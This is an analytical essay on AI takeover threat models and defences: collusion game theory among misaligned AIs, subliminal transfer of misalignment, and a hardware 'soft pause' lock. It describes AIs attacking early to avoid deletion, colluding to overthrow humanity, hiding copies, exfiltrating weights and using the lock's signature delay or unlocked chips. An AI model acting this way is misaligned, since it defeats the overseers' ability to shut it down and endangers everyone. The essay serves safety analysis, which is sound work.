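Leaders of AI companies sometimes endorse the same goal. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI and that the technology should give everyone more agency. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes his view that this would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. If Wang is right, one company's preference for tools would make little difference.

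Expecting somebody else to build dangerous AI can itself speed up the race. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticizes a plan that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, wants to keep available. Under this plan, safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as early as possible, then use their lead to make it safer before less careful companies caught up. Buterin thinks this amounts to an openly nationalistic race. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argues that if several groups adopted the plan, they might all treat one another's progress as a threat. He suggests that employees who think the work is too dangerous could quit and publicly explain why. Their company might replace them, but if enough people quit, governments might be more willing to restrict every company at once.

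### How much could a merged human contribute?

If people can't compete by giving instructions to tools, they might compete by connecting AI to their brains. Whether that would work depends partly on how much information a person can convey. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that deliberate human behavior carries only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion.

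A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The table applies the same conversion, about 5 bits per word, to other ways of communicating.

| Channel | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
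| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Brain implant, Stanford-led group (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Brain implant, San Francisco group (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Brain implant, Davis group (2024) | 32 | 3 |
| One AI writing 75 words a second | 4,500 | 375 |

The three implants helped people who could no longer speak clearly because of illness or paralysis. But all three were slower than ordinary speech, and the two faster ones got about a quarter of the words wrong. The figure for AI assumes an output of 100 tokens, or word fragments, per second. A company could run thousands of copies at that speed.

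Better electrodes would probably make implants faster, but Zheng and Meister think the brain would then limit how fast people could communicate. They predict that a healthy person with an implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that a telephone would work just as well. Cutting the delay to milliseconds, as Buterin describes, would not necessarily let a signal carry more information. It might help someone stop a robot arm, but not explain a complicated plan.

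Steering takes much less information than doing the work. A taxi passenger can choose among a million addresses with about 20 bits, which would take two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. Understanding the options is harder, because someone who reads 250 words a minute could read only about one-eighteenth of what a single AI in the table writes. They would need a summary, probably from another AI, and would have to trust it. Improving the brain or uploading it might remove this limit, but those are the parts of Buterin's path furthest from existing technology.

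In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin had two main doubts about merging humans with AI. He thought it would probably come too late, because dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years and brain-computer interfaces would take longer. He also doubted that the human would be useful in the combination, just as a bird built into an airplane would only slow it down. The same competition that led people to adopt AI would lead them to remove the human.

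Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence includes understanding people and playing political games, which humans evolved to do. Developers also train AI on huge amounts of text and video that people made, so in a sense they are already building an airplane around a bird. But this training only shows that human knowledge is useful for building AI, because a trained model can use what it learned from people without a person connected to it.

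Buterin acknowledged that competition might eventually defeat his plan, even if human minds were useful at first. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of uploaded humans who copy themselves until nobody has any time or money to spare. Buterin worried that such a society might gradually favor less conscious minds. If he lived there, he said, his first instinct might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99 percent of the speed of light. He didn't claim to know the right path to human superintelligence, and thought people should probably explore about ten paths at once.

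Merging with AI could also concentrate power, which d/acc is supposed to prevent. Nielsen argues that technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the designs are open. Anyone may modify an open-source web browser, but very few people have the skill and time, so nearly everyone uses the browser they are given. A superintelligent AI could rewrite it for them, but Nielsen expects this to help only somewhat, because specifying exactly what one wants is a skill, as it is in directing a film. People would depend on the makers even more if the software were part of their own minds.

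Wiblin concluded that merging people with AI would work only if governments could ban powerful AI without a human in it, which he called a heavy lift. Earlier in the interview, Buterin had suggested that a large brain-computer interface industry might create some support for limits, because its investors would have a financial reason to say that AI should stay connected to people. But those investors would not necessarily oppose AI agents, since a company that sold brain implants might make more money by connecting its customers to agents.

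## The case for relying on many AIs to check one another

If companies build powerful agents anyway, people might be safer with several of them than with one. Suppose three companies sell AIs of about equal ability. One runs a country's ports, another protects its banks, and the third works for its army. If the port AI held back food shipments to make the government obey it, the other two could help people reroute the ships, track down its copies and shut them off. If a single AI did all three jobs, people would have no comparable AI to help them stop it.

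Buterin's hope that the second-strongest AI could protect people from the strongest depends on this kind of balance. He thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. So he wants advanced AI to spread, and he also supports public AI projects, partly because they would give operators of vital infrastructure the tools to react quickly. But he doesn't think openness alone makes it good to speed up the most advanced AI.

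He also worries that political pressure would probably tie a single dominant AI closely to the military, which would make many ways of aligning it less likely to work. Even if everything went as well as in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, he sees no clear way for humanity to stop depending on the good behavior of one mind.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a skeptical response to the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, says the book expects a variety of AIs to reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution.

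Buterin himself was less hopeful in his 2023 essay. Ethereum's developers had to work deliberately to keep any one program or group from dominating the network. He feared that a balance among superintelligent AIs would be even less stable, because the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead. A balance of power also wouldn't prevent the failure Critch described, in which competing companies push people out without attacking them.

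In the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost, Tom Davidson concluded from Buterin's argument that if defenses give slightly weaker AIs a chance, the world might survive with only one company solving alignment. He saw this as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project. He thought a six-month lag would matter little, since installing defenses and taking over the world would both take years. Kokotajlo thought six months might be too long, and he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to put a careful company more than three months behind.

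Competition could also push misaligned AIs into attacking too soon. An AI with no rivals can wait until it is almost sure to win. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects its owners to delete it might prefer a small chance of success to none. An AI might also attack early because it overestimates its chances or wants something much smaller than the whole world. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. A failed attempt would warn people while the danger was still manageable. But more AIs would probably mean more attempts, and people would have to stop every one that could do lasting harm.

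### Would the AIs join forces?

Finnveden thinks that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. They could cooperate without sharing a goal. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to build factories would have different uses for the Earth, but each would rather have half of it than be switched off.

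*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates an argument from Drexler's 2019 report, which proposed splitting AI into separate services, that people can prevent collusion among AIs by design. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely and watch one another's behavior over many rounds. It is also easier if a plot can succeed without every AI taking part.

Drexler would reverse each of these conditions. A government that wanted to protect its water supply could have several AIs write competing plans and many others look for faults in those plans. The AIs would have different training and conflicting objectives, and could exchange information only through a few channels that people had chosen. Each would answer one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. Engineers already have ordinary reasons to do much of this, because competing proposals give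 better answers and varied critics catch more mistakes.

Suppose 20 critics each have a 10 percent chance of reporting a hidden flaw in a plan. At least one will report it about 88 percent of the time if their chances are independent, but only 10 percent of the time if they all behave identically.

Drexler's argument is about AIs that answer questions inside a structure people control. Finnveden worries about AIs that are far smarter than people and work throughout the economy. He thinks they would probably find a way to communicate. They might also cooperate without exchanging messages, if each could predict that the others would see the same advantage in keeping quiet. Drexler's structure would be more dependable with AIs only somewhat better than people. Some could then search for ways to seize power while others looked for ways to stop them.

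### What an informer would gain

Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would collude with one another rather than with some group of humans. If even one sided with humans, it could inform on the rest. Its choice would depend on what it could expect from each side.

Suppose the port AI and the bank AI are both misaligned and equally strong, and each must either join a plot or inform on the other. Controlling all future resources is worth 100 to each AI, controlling half is worth 50, and being shut down is worth 0. The plot needs both of them. If both join, it has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and giving each AI half of future resources, so joining is worth 40 to each. People offer any informer 5 percent of future resources, and each AI sees a 90 percent chance of getting it, so informing is worth 4.5. The table gives the port AI's payoff first. All the numbers are invented.

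| | Bank AI joins | Bank AI informs |
|---|---|---|
| **Port AI joins** | 40, 40 | 0, 4.5 |
| **Port AI informs** | 4.5, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The port AI should inform if it is sure the bank AI will inform, but it does far better by joining if it is sure the bank AI will join. When it is unsure, it gains by joining as long as it thinks the bank AI is more than about 11 percent likely to join, so Finnveden is right if the two AIs trust each other even a little.

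But the result changes easily. The next table shows what each choice is worth to the port AI under different assumptions. Except in the second row, the port AI is sure that the bank AI will join.

| Assumption | Joining | Informing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 40 | 4.5 | Join |
| The AIs can't communicate, and the port AI thinks the other is 10 percent likely to join | 4 | 4.5 | Inform |
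| People offer 80 percent of resources | 40 | 72 | Inform |
| People offer 80 percent, but the port AI sees only a 10 percent chance that they will pay | 40 | 8 | Join |
| People offer 80 percent, but believe a true accusation only half the time | 40 | 36 | Join |
| People offer 5 percent, but the port AI wants little: 5 percent is worth 95 to it and half is worth 100 | 80 | 85.5 | Inform |

#### Communication and numbers

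Davidson agreed that the AIs could probably communicate. He added that they would be no better at communicating with one another than with people, so this alone would not favor a deal among AIs.

A plot that needed more AIs would be harder to organize. If ten AIs had to join and would share the proceeds equally, joining would be worth at most 8 to each. With the 5 percent offer, an AI would join only if it thought there was more than a 56 percent chance that all nine others would. If the others decided independently, each would have to be about 94 percent likely to join. But this protection disappears if any three of the ten could take over by themselves.

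#### Appetite for resources

A commenter called GideonF suggested that one misaligned AI might help people defeat two others in exchange for 80 percent of the reachable universe. That would be much better for the AI than a three-way split.

Finnveden thought people were unlikely to make such an offer credibly. He put the chance below 50 percent even if the offer would prevent a takeover, and pointed out that giving away most of the future would itself be a great loss. Davidson replied that an AI might benefit less and less from each extra share of resources, as most people do from extra money. A modest reward could then be enough, and only a few people would have to agree to provide it. Finnveden accepted this for AIs that want few resources, which a large bitcoin wallet might satisfy, but his argument was about AIs that want a lot.

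#### Credible promises

Davidson argued that people have an advantage in making promises because they can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a takeover would intend to lie and break the law, so they would have less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning, and to countries where one coup follows another.

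Finnveden expected the AIs to rely less on promises than on arrangements that left each with some bargaining power after the takeover. He also doubted that a few sympathetic people could make a similar arrangement with an AI unless a government took part, because on their own they could not give the AI legal rights that others were unlikely to take away.

Distrust might not prevent collusion as much as Davidson hoped. An AI that valued resources as in the first table would be indifferent between a guaranteed half and an even chance of getting everything. So it could join a plot even if it expected its partner to turn on it later, as long as it thought it had an even chance of winning that fight and the fight would not destroy much. An AI that expected to lose would have more reason to report the plot.

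Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, rejected any deal with a superintelligence. People could neither check that it was sincere nor force it to keep its word, so it would betray them once they stopped being useful. Asking it for tools to enforce the deal would not help. Even if people demanded a mathematical proof that a tool worked, the AI could exploit bugs in the program that checked the proof, or mislead people about what the tool did.

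This is a strong objection to GideonF's plan, because an AI that had defeated all its rivals would have little reason to hand over the remaining 20 percent. It is a weaker objection to paying for information. If the bank AI told people where the port AI had hidden copies of itself, they could look for the copies without trusting the bank AI afterward. They would still have to find out whether the bank AI was hiding copies of its own.

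#### Judging the accusations

People would also need to decide which AI to believe. A guilty AI could accuse an innocent one, or two AIs could accuse each other. Finnveden thought that beyond some level of AI ability, people probably couldn't tell which group was misaligned, or which technical proposal would really leave humans in charge.

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Finnveden expected debate to stop working because the dispute might depend on things the AIs knew but people couldn't independently check, and because an AI might make an argument so long and complicated that nobody could find the mistake in it.

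Davidson thought there could still be strong evidence that people could understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself to outside computers, or experiments showing that it had withheld an answer it knew. He conceded that a careful AI might choose only plots too complicated for an informer to explain. But that would rule out simpler plots, so the threat of informers would still be useful.

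### AIs with the same faults

Nobody would need to pay an informer if at least one of the strong AIs were reliably on people's side. More companies make this more likely only if their AIs don't all go wrong together. Suppose each of five companies has a 50 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI. All five will do so only about 3 percent of the time if the chances are independent, but half the time if a single flaw in a method they all use determines the outcome.

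Demski suspected that the second case was closer to the truth. He wrote that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* similarly argued that AIs are much more alike than people, because the most powerful one can copy itself onto most of the world's computers. Someone replying agreed that many people underestimate this problem, but added that developers could make AIs' values differ by training them on synthetic data written for that purpose.

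*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the second leaderboard, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

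Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. This weakens the case for using the best available AIs to check one another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

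Still, two AIs can choose the same wrong answer on an exam without having the same goals, just as a badly worded question can mislead two students who have never met. The results are better evidence that an AI inspector would miss an unintentional mistake in a power grid's software than that it would help another AI sabotage the grid.

#### Subliminal learning

AIs could also pass traits to one another through text that seems harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method:

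1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

Students often name the teacher's favorite. More worryingly, Cloud and colleagues found that students could become misaligned from training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning, even after filtering.

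At first, diversity seemed to offer protection. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student began as the same model, but not when they started from different random settings. Their theoretical explanation was that if two models start out identical, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its internal settings in the direction the other's moved. Unrelated models store what they know differently, so there would be no reason to expect this of them.

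Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was fragile. They trained most students with LoRA, a common shortcut that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions the student received. One student named wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 percent when they were blank. The untrained model did so in about 9 percent.

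Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on both points. They found that a preference could pass to a student even when they trained the whole model, and even when teacher and student had different starting settings, training data, sizes and designs. But the effect was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same small model from the Pythia family, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group. The median increase for those students was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different design, only 14 percent of students did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

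Preferences passed between models more consistently when the student model wrote its own text and the teacher model supplied its own probabilities for each possible next word. With this method, Tang and colleagues transferred a liking for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Companies increasingly use similar methods to finish training their AIs.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment would spread in this way. They trained teacher models to give harmful answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice, and then used them to train students on harmless prompts. Misalignment passed even to students that wrote all their own answers and learned only from the probability the teacher assigned to each word, and it passed more strongly than when students copied the teacher's answers. But each student began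 as the same model as its teacher, so the results don't show that misalignment would spread between unrelated AIs. Tang and colleagues did test unrelated models, but only for preferences about animals, trees and colors.

A company that trains its AI with help from a rival's AI might therefore import faults that no filter would catch, though probably in a weaker form. The same method can also spread good behavior. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could make a misaligned student behave well again.

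Even without such contact, different companies' AIs could develop the same fault if the companies rewarded the same mistakes. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs both become misaligned because the companies are racing. Similar AIs would not necessarily be allies, since two that had learned to seek power might each want it for itself. But they would probably find it easier to predict each other, which is one of the conditions Drexler wants to avoid.

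Researchers have begun to look for collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of AI agents that divide up work, such as reviewing and testing software, and includes tests in which nobody prompts the agents to collude. Agents have much less to gain from colluding in these tests than from a takeover, so good behavior in them would be only mildly reassuring. The agents that coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 all came from OpenAI, so the attack is also weak evidence about what rival companies' AIs would do.

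### Defenders that obey the law

An aligned AI might lose to a misaligned one of equal ability. Steve Byrnes argued in 2022 that defenders who obey the law are handicapped against an attacker that accepts no limits.

Suppose the port AI turns against people and hides copies of itself on computers in 40 countries. It can steal money, blackmail officials and threaten to release a disease. The bank AI may be just as clever, but it can't legally break into those computers without permission from 40 governments, which may take weeks. Its owners could tell it to ignore the law, but people would then have to worry about the bank AI as well.

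The best answer is that these limits put defenders at a finite disadvantage, which greater resources could outweigh. In the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, the reply that accepted the point about similar AIs also denied that attackers have an infinite advantage. It did not claim that people were sure to be safe, and it covered only misaligned AIs that others completely dominate.

Suppose defenders need 20 computers to prevent the harm an attacker can do with one. Aligned AIs with 99 percent of the world's computing power would have 99 times as much as the attacker and should win, but with 90 percent they would have only 9 times as much and should lose. So a balance among equals might not be enough, and people would want the aligned AIs to be far stronger in total than any group of misaligned ones.

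Obeying the law also has advantages. The bank AI's owners can buy chips openly, ask the police for help and sign contracts that courts will enforce, while the port AI has to hide. Hardening would reduce the handicap further, since air filters and secure operating systems protect people without anyone breaking into a foreign computer. Governments could also agree in advance on how to authorize an emergency shutdown across borders within minutes. But Buterin's objection to central defenses, that an AI could capture them, would apply to that power too.

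Having more resources helps aligned AIs least against a weapon that has to work only once. If a misaligned AI with 1 percent of the world's computers could release a deadly disease, the aligned AIs running on the other 99 percent could protect people only if they had already prepared filters, tests and vaccines.

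## The case for a standby pause on computing power

People might find out that an AI was dangerous before they had enough filters, tests and vaccines to protect themselves. For such an emergency, Buterin proposed the soft pause, a standby ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. It relies on international bodies more than the rest of d/acc does, and much of its design limits what those bodies could do.

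Other groups want governments to act before anything goes wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would stop dangerous AI development until people can do it safely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

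### How the chips would work

A simple version of the soft pause would require owners to register their AI hardware and prove where it is, so that governments knew which data centers to close. In a more advanced version that Buterin describes, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received three cryptographic signatures each week. A cryptographic signature is a code that only its owner can produce but anyone can check. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each supply one signature, so any one of them could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

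The same signatures would work on every device, so the three bodies could not keep an army's chips running while they switched off everyone else's. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly change. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing rule because he expects militaries and the companies close to them to push hard for exemptions. Exceptions would be much harder to add to a technical lock than to a law ordering companies to shut down.

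Buterin aims for a cut of 90 to 99 percent instead of 100 because he doesn't want to put kill switches in consumer devices such as laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. He adds that going online every week for a signature would be annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the system to consumers. The size of the cut would therefore depend on how much of the world's computing power had the lock, and officials could not simply choose it.

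Buterin also thinks that limits on hardware would stay useful longer than rules written for one kind of AI. SB-1047, a failed California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open-source AI, but he later decided that it fit the AI of its day too closely. DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for far less, and newer models used a larger share of their computing power to answer questions rather than for training. A hardware cut would reduce the computing power available for both.

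The American government already restricts chip exports, but export controls rest on the assumption that only one side can be trusted with the chips. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner went further and argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead, then make China accept limits on its computers. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. If limits are necessary, he would rather they apply to everyone equally.

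### Who decides that it is time?

Buterin would use the soft pause if nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe. For this to work, someone must notice the danger, and officials must agree on what they are seeing, while there is still time to act.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't fix problems as they came up, as OpenAI would presumably do after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo replied that the worst failures might stay hidden. An AI that behaves well until it can win doesn't give the visible warning that an attack on another company does.

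Even a visible warning may be ambiguous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, compares AI with nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia can detect a missile launch by radar, and each knows that the other can. An AI warning would be more like a panel of notoriously divided experts deciding that someone might have launched missiles. In the race ending of AI 2027, an oversight committee has circumstantial evidence of sabotage and votes to continue.

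Requiring all three signatures makes it easier to act on such evidence, because any one body can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Suppose each body has a 40 percent chance of finding the evidence alarming enough to refuse, and decides independently. The chance that at least one refuses is 78 percent. If stopping the chips took two of the three, the chance would be only 35 percent. But requiring all three signatures also makes unnecessary pauses more likely. If each body had a 5 percent chance of refusing to sign over a false alarm in a given year, the chance of an unnecessary pause that year would be about 14 percent.

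An unnecessary pause could do a lot of damage. The city that let an AI order its water-treatment chemicals would lose that AI along with everyone else, because the three bodies could not exempt it. They would know this each week when they decided whether to sign, and would probably want stronger evidence for a pause as more of the essential services came to run on locked chips. The city could keep a smaller model ready on ordinary computers, but it would have to pay for that backup in advance, and the earlier example of the purchasing team suggests that many cities wouldn't.

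Any one of the three bodies could also threaten to withhold its signature to get something unrelated to AI. Buterin's all-or-nothing rule would at least discourage this, since the body's own supporters would lose the use of their chips too.

### Up to seven days late

Suppose the three bodies sign on Monday morning and discover on Monday afternoon that an AI is trying to escape. The chips already have permission to run for the rest of the week, so the shutdown could come almost seven days late. If the discovery were equally likely at any time of the week, the delay would average three and a half days.

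Kokotajlo imagines AI researchers that think 100 times as fast as people, so each could do nearly two years' worth of thinking in seven days. An AI that saw the alarm could spend that time copying itself, looking for weaknesses in the lock, or persuading officials that they had made a mistake.

Hourly signatures would cut the delay to an hour, but then a broken cable could shut down a data center before anyone repaired it. An emergency message could instead stop the chips at once. An AI or a dishonest owner might block that message, but blocking messages would also keep out the next week's signatures. So the two methods would work better together. The emergency message would stop most chips quickly, and the missing signature would stop the rest within a week. Governments could also cut the electricity to data centers they could reach.

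### The chips that would keep running

The lock would have little effect at first because it would go into new hardware. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the lock, chips without it would make up less than 10 percent of the total after about three years and four months, and less than 1 percent after about six years and eight months. If computing power grew fivefold every year, reaching those levels would take about 17 months and just under three years.

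But a falling percentage can be misleading because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the absolute number of chips that nobody monitors. Suppose the world has 20 million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a soft pause stops 99 percent of them. Each of the remaining 200,000 might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. In about 145 days, they could together perform 10²⁷ operations, the most Aguirre would let anyone use to train a system. If the pause stopped only 90 percent, the remaining two million chips could do it in about two weeks.

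This calculation assumes that the chips are connected in one place and that their owners use them all for the same job. Training a large model on laptops scattered around the world would be much harder. So a soft pause could be more dangerous if it missed a hidden data center than if it missed the same number of chips in millions of homes.

An AI that already exists is harder to stop, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If each copy needed eight chips, 200,000 chips could run 25,000 copies. The AI would first have to copy its weights, the numbers training produces that make up the model, onto those chips. A two-terabyte file of weights would take less than five hours to leave a data center over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

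As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Plan A would therefore make the connections so slow that stealing the weights over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices as they left. At 10 kilobits per second, the two-terabyte file would take about 50 years. But even with ideal compression, the same connection could carry the text from only about 27 copies of an AI that wrote 75 words a second. That may be enough for a laboratory where AIs work on alignment, but not for a data center that serves millions of customers, which would need another way to check what leaves the building.

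If an AI escaped and ran on unlocked chips, a soft pause could make things worse. Suppose the escaped AI has 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, all on unlocked chips, while AIs that work for people have the other 99.5 percent, an advantage of 199 to 1. If the pause cut the world's computing power by 99 percent, the escaped AI would have half of what remained. Buterin argues that having 10 to 100 times less computing power could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast battle against people. That is true if the AI depends on the locked chips, but otherwise the pause would mostly shut down its opponents.

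### Better software would offset the cut

Developers also need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, because they find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount has been falling threefold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a pause cuts computing power by a factor of *F*, then after *t* years developers can train models as capable as they could have trained with

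*gᵗ* / *F*

times their original computing power. They get back to where they started when this equals 1, which happens after

*t* = ln *F* / ln *g* years.

Buterin's guess about laptops suggests a much higher rate than threefold a year. He admits that the soft pause is a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If the supercomputer is a million times as fast as today's laptop, closing the gap in five years would take a 16-fold improvement every year. Some of that would come from faster laptops, so 16 is a high estimate for software alone.

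| Cut in computing power | Time to offset it if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | If it grows 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent (*F* = 10) | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 99 percent (*F* = 100) | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |

Even a 90 percent cut would last throughout a two-year pause at the slower rate, but a 99 percent cut wouldn't at the faster rate. The pause would still have some effect after these dates, because developers would have got further with ten times as many chips.

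The rate might fall during a pause, because researchers need computing power to try out new methods and many would lose the AIs that help them. But progress doesn't always come gradually. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, made training about 7.2 times as efficient, according to the same estimate. Another invention like it would immediately offset most of a 90 percent cut in computing power.

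The end of the pause could be dangerous too. If software improved threefold a year during a two-year pause, it would be nine times as efficient by the time the three bodies began to sign again. Developers would get all their chips back at once and could train models that would have taken nine times their computing power before the pause. The jump would be even bigger if factories had kept making chips in the meantime. To avoid it, the three bodies would need to turn the chips back on gradually, which they can't do with signatures that work on every device.

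### Checking the hardware

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising targets for checking what AI developers do, partly because advanced AI requires it. Governments could control where the hardware goes, change how companies design it, or both.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of checking where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This could start immediately, but only if countries let the inspectors in. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location remotely. Scher and colleagues think these methods are at an early stage and that owners could probably get around them, for example by refusing to update the chips' built-in software. They expect inspectors to need physical access at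 first.

A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every wire that carries information into or out of a data center. Each device would compute hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick some of the traffic, ask the owner for the original data, and use the hashes to check that it was genuine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system that would check random samples on computers cut off from any network. This system could distinguish training a new model from running an old one, or show whether a data center used only approved models.

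Kokotajlo estimates that verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, and thinks it might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center. Alexander reports that the technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready, so a government that waited for a clear warning before ordering it might not have it in time.

The soft pause would need less checking than a treaty that allowed some uses and banned others. Inspectors would only have to check that the lock was present and working, without learning what anyone had asked an AI. Buterin suggests random inspections. A government could still cheat by making chips without the lock, so inspectors would have to visit factories as well. But few factories can make advanced AI chips, and Alexander notes that they are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them.

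In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin pointed out that much of this work would also make computers more secure. A hospital buying a chip wants to know that it has no hidden back door, and a treaty inspector wants to know that nobody has disabled its lock. Both need a way to compare the finished chip with its design. Buterin mentioned IRIS, a project to make hardware easier to verify, as a starting point. Governments could therefore pay for some of the technology before agreeing on a treaty, and the money would not be wasted if they never agreed on one.

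But the lock would also create a new weakness, because someone who stopped one international body from signing could shut down every locked chip in the world. Keeping the chips running against the wishes of all three bodies would be harder, because an attacker would have to steal or forge all three signatures or defeat the lock itself. The design increases the risk of accidental shutdown to reduce the risk that nobody can stop the chips. That makes sense for a laboratory training a new AI, but less so for a hospital.

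### Stopping before there is a warning

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit training without waiting for a warning sign. It would prohibit anyone from using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but could do smaller training without permission. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit. Training DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about four times as many operations.

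Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, a secret cluster of 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one.

The treaty would allow existing AIs and specialized systems such as self-driving cars. But it would restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, because better software would otherwise gradually undo the limits on training. If software efficiency tripled every year, a cluster small enough to ignore today would be as useful in four years as one 81 times its size is now. Without limits on research, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the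 skills for this research, so intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers could reveal most violations. Buterin's proposal does not restrict research, which makes it easier to accept but limits how long the pause can work.

They have two main reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments that plan to stop at the last moment may miss it. And once someone has trained a dangerous model, banning further training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people run models, which takes more intrusive monitoring.

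The soft pause partly addresses the second point, since locking the chips would stop whatever was running on them, but it doesn't address the first. If the most dangerous AI hides its aims, the three bodies might sign every week until it was too late. The draft treaty, on the other hand, would give up many of the benefits of better AI from the day it took effect, even if the danger was less close than its supporters fear. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if alignment turns out to be hard, and they would lift it only under conditions such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems.

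They also reject defensive technology as a substitute, partly because, like their colleagues at MIRI, they expect some new kind of attack to be too difficult to defend against. They add that even if people can eventually secure all critical computer systems, AIs will probably become good at attacking them first. Buterin could reply that this is a reason to buy time with the soft pause, and that people would still need something useful to do with that time.

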